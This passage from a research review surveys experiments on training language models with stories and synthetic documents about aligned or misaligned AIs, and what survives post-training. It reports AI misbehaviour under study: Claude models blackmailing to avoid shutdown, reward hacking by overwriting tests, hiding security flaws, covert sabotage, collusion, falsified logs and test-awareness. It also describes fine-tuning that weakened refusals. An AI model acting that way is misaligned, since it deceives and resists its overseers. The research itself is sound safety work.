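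The later test had a good chance of detecting drift in the model trained with misaligned documents throughout. Post-training had lowered that model's rate by 24 points, so a full return would have raised it by the same amount. The control is less informative because its rate had fallen by less than 4 points, measured with a prompt that called it an AI assistant, as the base-model prompt did.

The December result also had a weakness. With no system prompt, post-training had barely improved the model trained on misaligned documents and had made the control slightly worse, so there were almost no gains to lose. The gains that disappeared must have been mainly those measured under the other prompt, which told the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Further training may have weakened the model's response to that instruction without reviving anything it had learned about AI characters.

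So much changed between the two tests that the different outcome can't be attributed to any single change. The second test used more tokens, so it is unlikely to have been too short to show the earlier effect. The fine-tuning material may matter more than the length. By February, post-training already included the multiple-choice questions and a good deal of Python code, so the benign fine-tuning material was similar to what the models had already seen. A long run on unfamiliar material, such as customer-service conversations or legal documents, might disturb the models more.

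The December finding is no longer evidence that assistants drift back towards the stories in their pretraining data. The February finding doesn't rule out drift in general, since it comes from one kind of fine-tuning on small models. But it removes the only direct evidence for drift that came from an experiment on documents about AI conduct, and the opposing fine-tuning used by Ji and colleagues is a weak substitute. It also removes a reason to expect that benign fine-tuning alone will further improve a model trained on aligned documents.

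### Harmful fine-tuning after aligned documents

If early documents gave a model deeply rooted good conduct, the model should also withstand some training on bad conduct. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmful material from one narrow field can make a model misaligned in many others, which they call *emergent misalignment*. Tice and colleagues tested whether early documents protect against it. They used their four main models, which were the control, the filtered model and the two trained with aligned or misaligned documents throughout. They fine-tuned each model on conversations in which an assistant gives harmful advice on a single subject, and ran the test separately for three subjects.

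All four models became broadly misaligned after training on each of the three subjects. The rates varied, but no kind of pretraining data gave consistent protection. The model pretrained with aligned documents had started with by far the lowest misalignment rate, but it was as vulnerable as the rest. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it recommended absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity.

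This is a serious limit on how deeply early documents affect a model. They changed the assistant's default behaviour, but the model had also learned other ways to behave, and the harmful conversations brought these out. In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, a little contrary fine-tuning likewise overrode a much larger body of documents.

Tice and colleagues ran this test only on models with documents throughout their training, so it doesn't show whether late documents would have protected them any better. O'Brien and colleagues got some protection in their 120-billion-parameter model from late documents they had written to limit how far bad behaviour learned in training would spread. The two studies used different models and fine-tuning, so comparing them can't show which placement protects better, but the second shows that documents can offer this kind of protection without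 being present from the start.

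## What is left after post-training at the large laboratories

Most of the models in the experiments so far were small, and few of them had any reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic have used similar documents to train models closer to their commercial ones, with heavier post-training. Both added the documents between pretraining and post-training. Their results show how much documents added at this stage still matter after reinforcement learning, but not whether adding them at another stage would have worked better.

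### OpenAI's three runs

OpenAI published its experiment in March 2026. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, after standard pretraining and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs that Tice and colleagues had released, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs. The third version, the control, skipped this step. OpenAI calls the step midtraining, but it was closer to continued pretraining because it was a separate run on only these documents.

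Only some of the documents are fiction. One aligned document outlines a film about an AI that checks another AI's code in a data centre and has to choose between deception and honesty. One misaligned document is a news feature about a monitoring AI that finds a security flaw and does not report it. OpenAI did not test the fiction separately, so its results apply to the mixture as a whole.

All three versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or interfered with the documents' effect. Leaving it out makes that effect easier to isolate, but also makes the finished models unlike any assistant a company would release. The three models did about equally well on science and programming tests, so differences in ability can't explain differences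 in their behaviour.

The tests closest to the documents were the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues had written. As expected, the model trained on aligned documents did best on these, the control came second and the model trained on misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often than the original models had. On the textbook questions, which are slightly further from the documents, the gap was smaller still.

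OpenAI also ran seven tests of conversation. Among other things, these measured how well the models followed the company's published rules, how often they deceived users when continuing real ChatGPT conversations, and whether they would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. On five of the seven, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The first model did better on the blackmail test, and the second did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in twelve fields, such as health, education and law. Both models scored at least as well as the control on every test.

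The last group consisted of agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions instead of only answering. Some check whether the model secretly breaks rules or underperforms on purpose. Others are programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The three models' averages did not differ significantly. The model with aligned documents did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs, but worst on one that required it to verify a long document.

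### Forgetting the lesson or applying it too narrowly

Two failures could explain why the chat and agentic tests showed no effect. Suppose a model learns to report security flaws from documents that describe AIs doing so. Later training may erase that tendency, which is a failure to persist. Or the model may keep the tendency but apply it only in situations like those in the documents, which is a failure to generalise.

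OpenAI writes in its summary that the effects of the misaligned documents "tend to disappear" during reasoning post-training, and that the effects of the aligned documents did not generalise to more realistic tests. The detailed results support the second claim better than the first. The finished models still differed clearly on the multiple-choice questions, and the effect of the misaligned documents did not fade steadily during reinforcement learning. The score of the model trained on them rose and then fell again, while the scores of the control and the model trained on aligned documents stayed level or fell slightly.

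The other tests showed no consistent difference, perhaps because the documents' effect didn't generalise, but it may also have failed to persist. A model fresh from continued pretraining can't yet hold a conversation or carry out an agentic task reliably, so its behaviour before reinforcement learning is hard to measure. The documents might have given it a tendency that reinforcement learning removed before it could show up in chat. OpenAI found that scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, which mattered more than the documents in both chat and agentic tasks.

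The researchers suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that other kinds of document might work better, and that the effect might persist better through reinforcement learning if the documents were inserted earlier. Minder and colleagues' results give some support to the last suggestion, since comments added throughout pretraining improved their models' choices in moral dilemmas and comments added late did not. But their models had no reinforcement learning either.

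### Anthropic's stories and constitution documents

Anthropic obtained a much more encouraging result using actual stories. It had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. In the scenario, the model learns from a firm's emails that the firm is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short public account of the work, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

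Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the fuller account in *Teaching Claude Why*. In their experiments with documents, they trained a base model on the documents, then fine-tuned it on a small, general set of chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation. The control model received only the fine-tuning. As at OpenAI, the documents came after pretraining and before any post-training.

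The documents in the first experiment were 14 million tokens of fiction. The researchers showed a base model Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives by those principles. The stories significantly reduced misaligned behaviour, even though they weren't written about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

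Later the researchers added about 12,000 stories, some 30 million tokens, to a larger collection of documents about the constitution. This reduced blackmail and other misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the collection alone. Many of the stories are about ordinary but difficult conversations. They describe the AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism or stays calm, so the reader learns what it does and why.

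These results are the best evidence so far that fiction can change how an assistant behaves. In contrast, the two story collections that Tice and colleagues tried had poor results. Anthropic's stories were much shorter, averaging about 2,500 tokens, and more of their text seems to concern the AI's own decisions, which fits the density explanation. But the models also differed greatly, and Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters. They think the emphasis on psychological health is important, but allow that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work just as well.

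The largest reduction came from a large collection of constitution documents with an emphasis on positive stories, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. More text helped throughout the range tested, up to about 350 million tokens.

To see whether the improvement would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, the company's smaller line. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three also had constitution documents, and two of those had fine-tuning conversations chosen to teach harmlessness or to explain the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned at the start of this stage were still better aligned at the end.

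This is good evidence that the documents' effect persists through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But that training rewards conduct like that in the documents, so it was unlikely to undo it. A long run on programming problems might have weakened the effect more, especially if some of the problems rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in such a setting. They also didn't test how a model trained on stories alone changed during reinforcement learning.

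The documents taught facts about the constitution more reliably than chat transcripts with the same content did. But the models did not fully connect those facts with themselves. They gave answers closer to the constitution when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The second premise of the argument for transfer therefore held only in part.

### What worked better than documents

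Kutasov and colleagues got their lowest misalignment rates by training on conversations. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, a finished assistant that chose the misaligned action in an average of 22 per cent of cases across three scenarios. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a temptation very similar to those in the scenarios lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Using 85 million tokens of such transcripts lowered it to about 1 per cent.

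Another set of conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, matched that result with just 3 million tokens. For example, the architect of a power grid's computer security asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to act with less human approval. Claude wrote the answers and then revised them against the constitution. Without the final revision, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

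The 1 per cent from these conversations and the 19 per cent from the documents are not directly comparable. The conversations were used to train a finished assistant, while the documents were used to train a base model, and the 19 per cent comes from the blackmail test alone. Still, the conversations contain only 3 million tokens, about a hundredth of the amount in the largest document collections. A developer who had to choose would have good reason to begin with the conversations, though Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of the different methods add up.

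### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

When Anthropic announced the work, it blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported. Stories about evil machines are scattered through pretraining data. If they caused the blackmail, fiction introduced that early in training can still affect a model's behaviour after full commercial post-training.

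Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned to expect of AIs in stories. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. They also found that reinforcement learning reduced misaligned behaviour, which makes it less likely that post-training caused it.

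The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* objects that none of this shows science fiction to be the cause. Its author accepts that models learn to imitate characters in pretraining, but points out that Anthropic's claim is narrower, because it singles out text about evil AI. In the discussion below the post, the author offers two other explanations that fit the same results:

- The scenario contains obvious plot devices, such as the affair, and the model has read many stories in which one human blackmails another. It may simply have taken the part of an employee about to lose a job.
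- Reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak drive towards power, and the model may have seen that blackmail would serve it.

On either account, a large number of stories about well-behaved AIs could still overwhelm the tendency.

One commenter replied that the post confuses the cause of the blackmail with the best remedy for it. A few million tokens of good advice may outweigh what a model learned in pretraining, but that doesn't show where the original behaviour came from. The experiments with positive stories do show that changing the model's expectations of AIs can alter its conduct even after later training. The commenter considered this useful but not conclusive evidence for Anthropic's explanation.

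The commenter is right that a better remedy doesn't refute the explanation, but the critic's main objection stands. A treatment can work without reversing the original cause, as when a painkiller relieves a headache caused by lack of sleep. To show that fiction about AI in particular contributed to the blackmail, someone would have to remove it from pretraining, leave in stories of human blackmail, and measure the difference. Tice and colleagues lowered misalignment by filtering out most discussion of AI, but their filter also removed news and research, and their test was multiple choice. The blackmail is therefore only a possible case of early fiction still affecting a model's behaviour after post-training.

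### The earlier study of reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a January 2025 study by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, had already tracked the effects of training on documents about reward hacking through several kinds of post-training. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by violating the intent of a request, as when a programming assistant rewrites the test that is supposed to check its code.

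Hu and colleagues trained pretrained models for three passes on one of two sets of documents. One set, of about 150 million tokens, described Claude as a model that always hacks its reward when it can, and the other, of 92 million tokens, described it as one that never does. The claims were invented, but the documents discussed the behaviour instead of acting it out, so they are less like stories than the documents in the other two studies.

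In a Haiku base model, the pro-hacking documents raised the rate of hacking on one set of tasks from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent, and the other documents lowered it to 2.9 per cent. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of an answer, to see the effect in a working assistant. The model trained on pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09 per cent of programming tasks, compared with 0.02 per cent for the control.

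More realistic post-training removed most of these effects. Hu and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on conversations and, separately, reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both reduced attempts to overwrite the tests to zero or nearly zero. They also removed the increase in deception, except in one version of reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent.

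Some milder effects remained after post-training. Models trained on the documents in favour of hacking still hacked slightly more after every kind of post-training, although some of these differences could be due to chance. The documents against hacking still lowered the rate of hacking after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning weakens the documents' effect more because it makes the model imitate text it didn't write, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. A commercial assistant usually goes through both, so they expected even less of the effect to remain.

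A further experiment suggests that post-training can hide the effects of earlier training without removing them. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the models to be helpful, after which all of them reasoned little about reward. They then trained the models in an artificial setting that accepted hacks as correct solutions. All the models learned to hack more, but those trained earlier on the documents in favour of hacking reasoned about reward far more often than the rest, so the documents still had an effect that the tests before this stage did not detect. A company that measured its assistant only once, straight after post-training, could wrongly conclude that a set of stories had no lasting effect.

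### Why the results differ

| | Hu and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Claims about Claude and reward hacking | Scenarios in which AIs act well or badly, some of them fiction | Documents on Claude's constitution, and stories |
| Tokens | 92 or 150 million, three passes | 340 million | 14 million of stories alone; over 300 million in the largest mixtures |
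| Later training | Chat fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for good conduct | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning | General chat fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| What remained | Small, uneven effects | A clear gap on questions like the documents, little elsewhere | A lead in alignment throughout reinforcement learning |

Anthropic and OpenAI added the documents at the same point in training, and their largest collections were about the same size, so neither timing nor the amount of text can explain why Anthropic succeeded where OpenAI largely failed.

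Later training is a more likely explanation. Anthropic's reinforcement learning pushed behaviour in the same direction as its documents, while OpenAI's was on mathematics and code. But if unrelated training left the documents' effect intact, OpenAI should have found a difference in chat. So this explanation works only if training on mathematics and code weakens what a model has learned about conduct from documents, or if OpenAI's model had learned little about chat from the documents in the first place.

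The content of the documents could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results. Most of Anthropic's documents described one character, Claude, in many situations, and the company then trained an assistant to be that character. OpenAI's documents described many different AIs facing a fairly narrow set of dilemmas, and nothing in them told the model which AI it was. However, Anthropic's first 14 million tokens of stories weren't specifically about Claude and still had an effect.

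The tests also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Both companies used a version of the blackmail scenario, and OpenAI too found less blackmail after aligned documents than after misaligned ones. It also reports that training on documents brought substantial improvements over the control on this test. Anthropic compared its documents only with no documents at all, so some of the fall from 65 to 19 per cent might have happened with any large body of text about how AIs behave. A control trained on documents about a badly behaved Claude, or about something unrelated, would show how much.

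Baines and colleagues isolated one of these differences, the method of later training, in a variant of their experiment with the dispatchers' charter. They trained a Gemma base model on the charter documents and added the resulting parameter changes to the finished assistant built from the same base. After supervised fine-tuning on examples that fitted both the charter and the profit motive, the charter documents raised the share of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points, and the model chose profit more often.

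When Baines and colleagues let the model reason before answering, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose profit anyway. Training had changed how the model used the information without removing it. Hu and colleagues reported a seemingly contradictory result, that reinforcement learning preserved more of their documents' effect than supervised fine-tuning did, but their fine-tuning conversations demonstrated ordinary good conduct, which competed with the documents. The dispatch examples were compatible with the charter and gave the model a chance to apply it. Whether a method preserves an effect probably depends on what its examples reward or demonstrate.

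More recent work from the laboratories doesn't settle the matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a written specification of their values before fine-tuning them. Two models given the same fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification they had read about. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, describes a similar method for Gemini 3 Flash, training the model first on documents about its traits and then on chats in which it displays them. Google DeepMind credits the chats with making the traits robust in unfamiliar situations, which fits Anthropic's experience with advice conversations. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, covers alignment training designed by AI agents and acknowledges that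 nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### When documents about bad conduct help

In OpenAI's strangest result, documents about misaligned AIs never made its model behave worse than the control in conversation, and sometimes made it behave better. On the benchmark of difficult trade-offs, they improved its behaviour more than documents about aligned AIs did. Tice and colleagues had found a similar reversal in the model given documents about misaligned AIs throughout training.

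OpenAI's tentative explanation is that any documents about alignment, good or bad, make alignment failures more salient to the model. A model that already has a clear idea of what deception looks like may need fewer examples to learn to avoid it. Tice and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their own reversal.

Some independent support comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They began with the way a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to represent them in, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. If v_i is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its *entanglement* is its greatest overlap with any other concept:

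E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Suppose the direction for toxic language has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal language. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from informality, so a developer who wants less toxic language ends up with a stiff and less capable model. If the two directions did not overlap, the push would change only the toxicity.

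Li and colleagues trained very small models on artificial sequences and made one kind rarer than the others. The rare sequences had more entangled representations, and the entanglement fell as the models saw more of those sequences. By analogy, a model that has read very little toxic text may not be able to separate toxicity cleanly from other concepts.

They then tested the idea by training models with a billion parameters on the same clean web text, mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of each model's training text. Linear probes detected toxicity more accurately in the model with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one with none. The table shows toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for text the models wrote in response to one set of prompts.

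| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text. Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan was 8 points more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without 4chan data, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Strong steering harmed the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than it harmed the clean model's. With weak steering, the two models predicted text about equally well.

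Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up about 10 per cent of the training data. It rose with larger shares, though it stayed below the level of the clean model. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10 per cent as a general rule, since the best amount probably depends on the size of the model and its data.

Developers have some reason to hesitate before removing every story about an evil machine. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* weakly favours taking such characters out of pretraining while keeping serious arguments about why an AI might seek power. If the salience hypothesis is right, including a moderate number of villains might help, as long as post-training also teaches the model not to behave like them. Where post-training leaves a gap, as Anthropic believes it did for agentic tasks, including the same villains could make the model's behaviour worse.

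But forum posts are not stories, and abusive language is much easier to recognise than a plan to deceive an overseer. Li and colleagues also mixed the toxic text into pretraining, whereas OpenAI added its documents afterwards. The difference in treatments matters even more. Steering, which directly targets toxicity, produced the largest benefits, and supervised fine-tuning on general material produced the smallest, where the difference was less than 2 points. OpenAI's post-training was also general and contained no safety training, so it isn't clear what would have taught its model to avoid the failures the documents had made salient.

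OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents may make models better at noticing when they are being tested. Both kinds of document describe AIs in situations much like those in safety tests, and a model that recognised such a test might behave well only during the test. In that case, the better scores after training on misaligned documents would not show that the model behaves better in ordinary use. OpenAI plans to check this in future work.

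## Adding stories to a finished assistant

OpenAI and Anthropic trained base models on documents and then turned the models into assistants. A developer can instead train a finished assistant on stories. Researchers have often done this with documents about false facts, and they have trained new personalities into finished assistants, but neither kind of work directly tests the effect of fiction.

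A finished assistant already has a character, usually with a name, so a story about any other AI is about a different character. The developer can reduce this problem by writing stories about the assistant that use its name.

The assistant has also already been trained on a chat format, so whatever it learns from plain prose has to carry over to conversation without further training. When the documents come before post-training, later training can help with this. The specification documents that Li and colleagues used worked by changing what the models learned from the fine-tuning that followed, and Kutasov and colleagues found that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. When stories come last, no later training helps them carry over or weakens their effect until someone fine-tunes the assistant again. The effect of that fine-tuning may not matter to a company that never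 retrains its assistant, but it matters much more for an open model that thousands of people will download and adapt.

### How to fine-tune on synthetic documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They wanted assistants such as Claude 3.5 Haiku to believe false claims, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Their procedure has five steps.

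1. The researchers write a *universe context*, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and draw a list of key facts from it.
2. For each key fact, a language model suggests kinds of document that might mention it, such as a textbook or a news article.
3. The model turns each kind into specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
4. The model criticises and revises every document to make it more realistic and consistent.
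5. The researchers fine-tune the assistant on the documents as if they were more pretraining text.

For stories, the universe context could describe a character, and the key facts could be its habits, such as reporting mistakes nobody else has noticed.

Wang and colleagues originally reported that the revision step made a large difference. In June 2025 they discovered that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. Anyone who generates thousands of stories about one character could make the same mistake, and the character would then behave differently from one story to the next.

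Stewart Slocum and colleagues refined the method in *Believe It or Not*. They usually trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 to generate. Models typically began to adopt a false fact with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With the total fixed at 40,000, more varied writing prompts hardly changed the models' answers to direct questions, but made them much better at using the fact in indirectly related problems. A developer who wants a model to apply a character's honesty in situations unlike those in the stories has a similar reason to vary the stories.

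Slocum and colleagues also added 40,000 ordinary web pages to the training data and put a short tag in front of each synthetic document. The model received the tag as input but was not trained to predict it. Without these precautions, the model mentioned the implanted fact when answering questions that had little to do with it. With the tag, the model can learn to mention the fact mainly when the tag is present, while still treating it as true when the tag is absent.

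Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in the model. Slocum and colleagues instead used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves each original grid of parameters W alone and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d. The rank r limits how complex the correction can be. With d = 8,192 and r = 64, their usual rank, W contains about 67 million numbers and the correction about 1 million. At rank 1, a single pass over the documents worked much worse, but ten passes restored a strong effect. A developer can store the correction separately and remove it to get the old assistant back, which is impossible with stories from pretraining.

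Plain documents seem to work at least as well as conversations, even for a model already trained to chat. Slocum and colleagues tried replacing the documents with conversations in which the assistant states the false fact. The conversations worked as well as the documents when the model trained on both sides, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's side, which is the normal practice. The researchers had no way to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on plain documents, so they used conversations, which also produced strong belief in the false facts.

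### How deeply implanted facts take hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant. They measured the depth of each belief in three ways.

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. They asked the model that believed in hot ovens to write software for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
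- *Robustness* is whether the belief survives a challenge. They told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns.
- *Internal representation* is whether the model's activations treat the fact as true. They trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted ones.

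Models trained on the documents did well on all three, except with the least plausible facts. They used the implanted facts in practical tasks that looked nothing like the training documents. In debate they often defended the facts and tried to persuade their opponent. Stating the same facts in a system prompt also changed what the model did in tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged.

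A harder test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, plus 20 facts that the researchers had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the facts and tested it on the remaining one. The table shows the probe's results alongside the larger model's behaviour under challenge.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Detected by the harder probe |
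|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| Event before that date | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | 2 of 5 facts |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Flagrant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Some gave way | Yes |

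The probe may have detected some quirk of the synthetic text, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the content. For instance, words expressing surprise were far more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages.

A model can adopt a false belief in some tasks but not in others. In the gravity example, it used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the model assigned to the false answers before training was a good predictor of such failures, and explained about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most of the tests.

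Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of making a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reason for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, and none consistently weakened the false beliefs. Larger models held the beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a more capable one might be better at noticing that training had given it false beliefs.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests training a model to believe whatever facts its prompt lists, as a compromise between prompting and training on documents. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs held up less well under repeated argument than those from ordinary document training. Even when all the training comes after post-training, training a model on text seems to affect its beliefs more durably than putting the text in its prompt.

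The measurements are open to doubt. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of the work by Wang and colleagues, argues that metrics are the core problem because a language model has many belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief to check.

### From believing a fact to behaving like a character

Slocum and colleagues say that they studied isolated facts and that many uses in AI safety may need normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what one ought to do. An assistant that writes 450°F into the oven software is still trying to help the cook, and the documents have only changed its information. But the assistant already knows that it could report its own mistakes, so a story about an AI that does this has to change which option the assistant picks.

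The results would carry over only if the model treated the character's conduct as a guide to its own. The cake documents didn't require this, because the right oven temperature is the same for everyone. Even the documents about Claude that Kutasov and colleagues used only partly got the model to do this.

The conduct in the stories would also have to be plausible for that assistant. If plausibility matters for conduct as it does for facts, stories could easily strengthen a habit the assistant shows occasionally, but could not easily create one that post-training had almost eliminated. An assistant with long training in honesty should then be hard to corrupt with a few thousand stories about liars. Nobody has tested this, and there is reason to doubt it, because narrow fine-tuning on harmful advice easily misaligned Tice and colleagues' models.

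Finally, the model would have to keep behaving as the stories taught it even when it had a reason not to. Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to hide security holes in a user's program. The model sometimes added such comments, although it recognised the claim as false when it saw the true and false versions side by side. So a model can act on a document it doesn't believe, which is mildly encouraging for fiction. But the documents only gave the model a means to a goal set by the instruction, and the model also added the comments when the prompt simply stated the claim.

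*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* comes closer to studying values, and reports fine-tuning models on conversations that express liberal or conservative views. The models' answers shifted less when the questions were less similar in meaning to the training conversations, though the fine-tuning still affected a separate task that measures gender bias. A story's effect might fade in the same way, but these conversations stated opinions outright, which stories usually don't.

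### Training the character directly

Developers also give a finished assistant a character without using any documents. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this method in *Open Character Training* and tested it on three finished assistants with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each assistant to take on eleven characters in turn, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, one devoted to human flourishing and one that secretly sabotages its users.

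Each character began as about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". A larger model then answered a set of prompts in character, the assistant answered the same prompts in its usual way, and preference optimisation trained the assistant to favour the larger model's answers. In the last step, the assistant generated 10,000 reflections on itself, some in the form of an encyclopedia biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself, and was then trained on all of them. These texts are probably the closest this work comes to stories with the assistant as the main character.

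Maiya and colleagues then tried to make the models drop their characters, using instructions such as to stop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They trained a separate classifier to guess the character from the response. Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to the standard helpful assistant. Steering the activations maintained the character well in two of the models and badly in the third. Character training was the most robust method on average.

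In another test, the original assistant wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained assistant wrote the second after the user said "Tell me more". The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how reliably the classifier recognised the intended character in the second answer.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
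| With the self-written texts as well | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Training on the self-written texts clearly helped, but it also increased the total amount of training, which may explain some of the gain. The classifier also measured style as much as behaviour. A poetic assistant is easy to recognise from its metaphors, but they don't show whether it would hide an error if given the chance.

The result most relevant to placement is that a short course of training at the end made three models' trait preferences much more alike. Maiya and colleagues had each model choose between pairs of traits from a list of about 150, then ranked the traits by how often the model adopted them. Training on the loving character raised the average correlation between the models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, although the models came from three companies and had different pretraining and post-training. This counts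 against the idea that early data fixes an assistant's character, at least for traits of style. Part of the agreement may be an artefact, because all three models were trained to imitate the same larger model, which also judged which trait each response showed.

These tests challenge the character only through the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. They show that the character withstands a user who argues with it, but a character that ignores a hostile instruction might still fade during a week of fine-tuning on legal documents. Wang and colleagues left a related question about beliefs open. They suggested a stricter test in which researchers fine-tune a model to distinguish its implanted beliefs from its true ones.

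### The costs of coming last

Any damage done by late stories remains in the finished assistant, since no later stage repairs it. The most visible kind is the assistant's tendency to mention recent training material in unrelated answers. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of a drug's approval in a model, which then mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Web text and the tag reduced such intrusions but did not eliminate them. An assistant trained on a novel would have a similar problem if it mentioned a companion from the book in answers about tax returns.

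Training a finished assistant on new documents can also weaken its safety training. Wang and colleagues taught Claude 3.5 Haiku false information about four dangerous subjects, so that anyone who got past its refusals would learn nothing useful. Its score on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90. An automated search also found text that broke down the retrained models' refusals, after failing to find any that worked on the original. Stories about a kind robot would probably do less harm than documents about poisons, but a developer would still have to test whether the model's refusals had weakened.

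The effects can spread to unrelated beliefs, especially in small models. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that beliefs that should have stayed the same changed in a 3-billion-parameter model but were more stable in an 8-billion-parameter model.

The evidence on capabilities is more reassuring. Wang and colleagues found little change in general ability. Maiya and colleagues also conclude that character training does no damage, except with the sabotaging character, whose wrong answers may be deliberate. However, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 per cent to 47.9 with the flourishing character and 47.4 with the loving one, with standard errors of only about 1 point. The same two versions gained more than 10 points on a test of common-sense reasoning.

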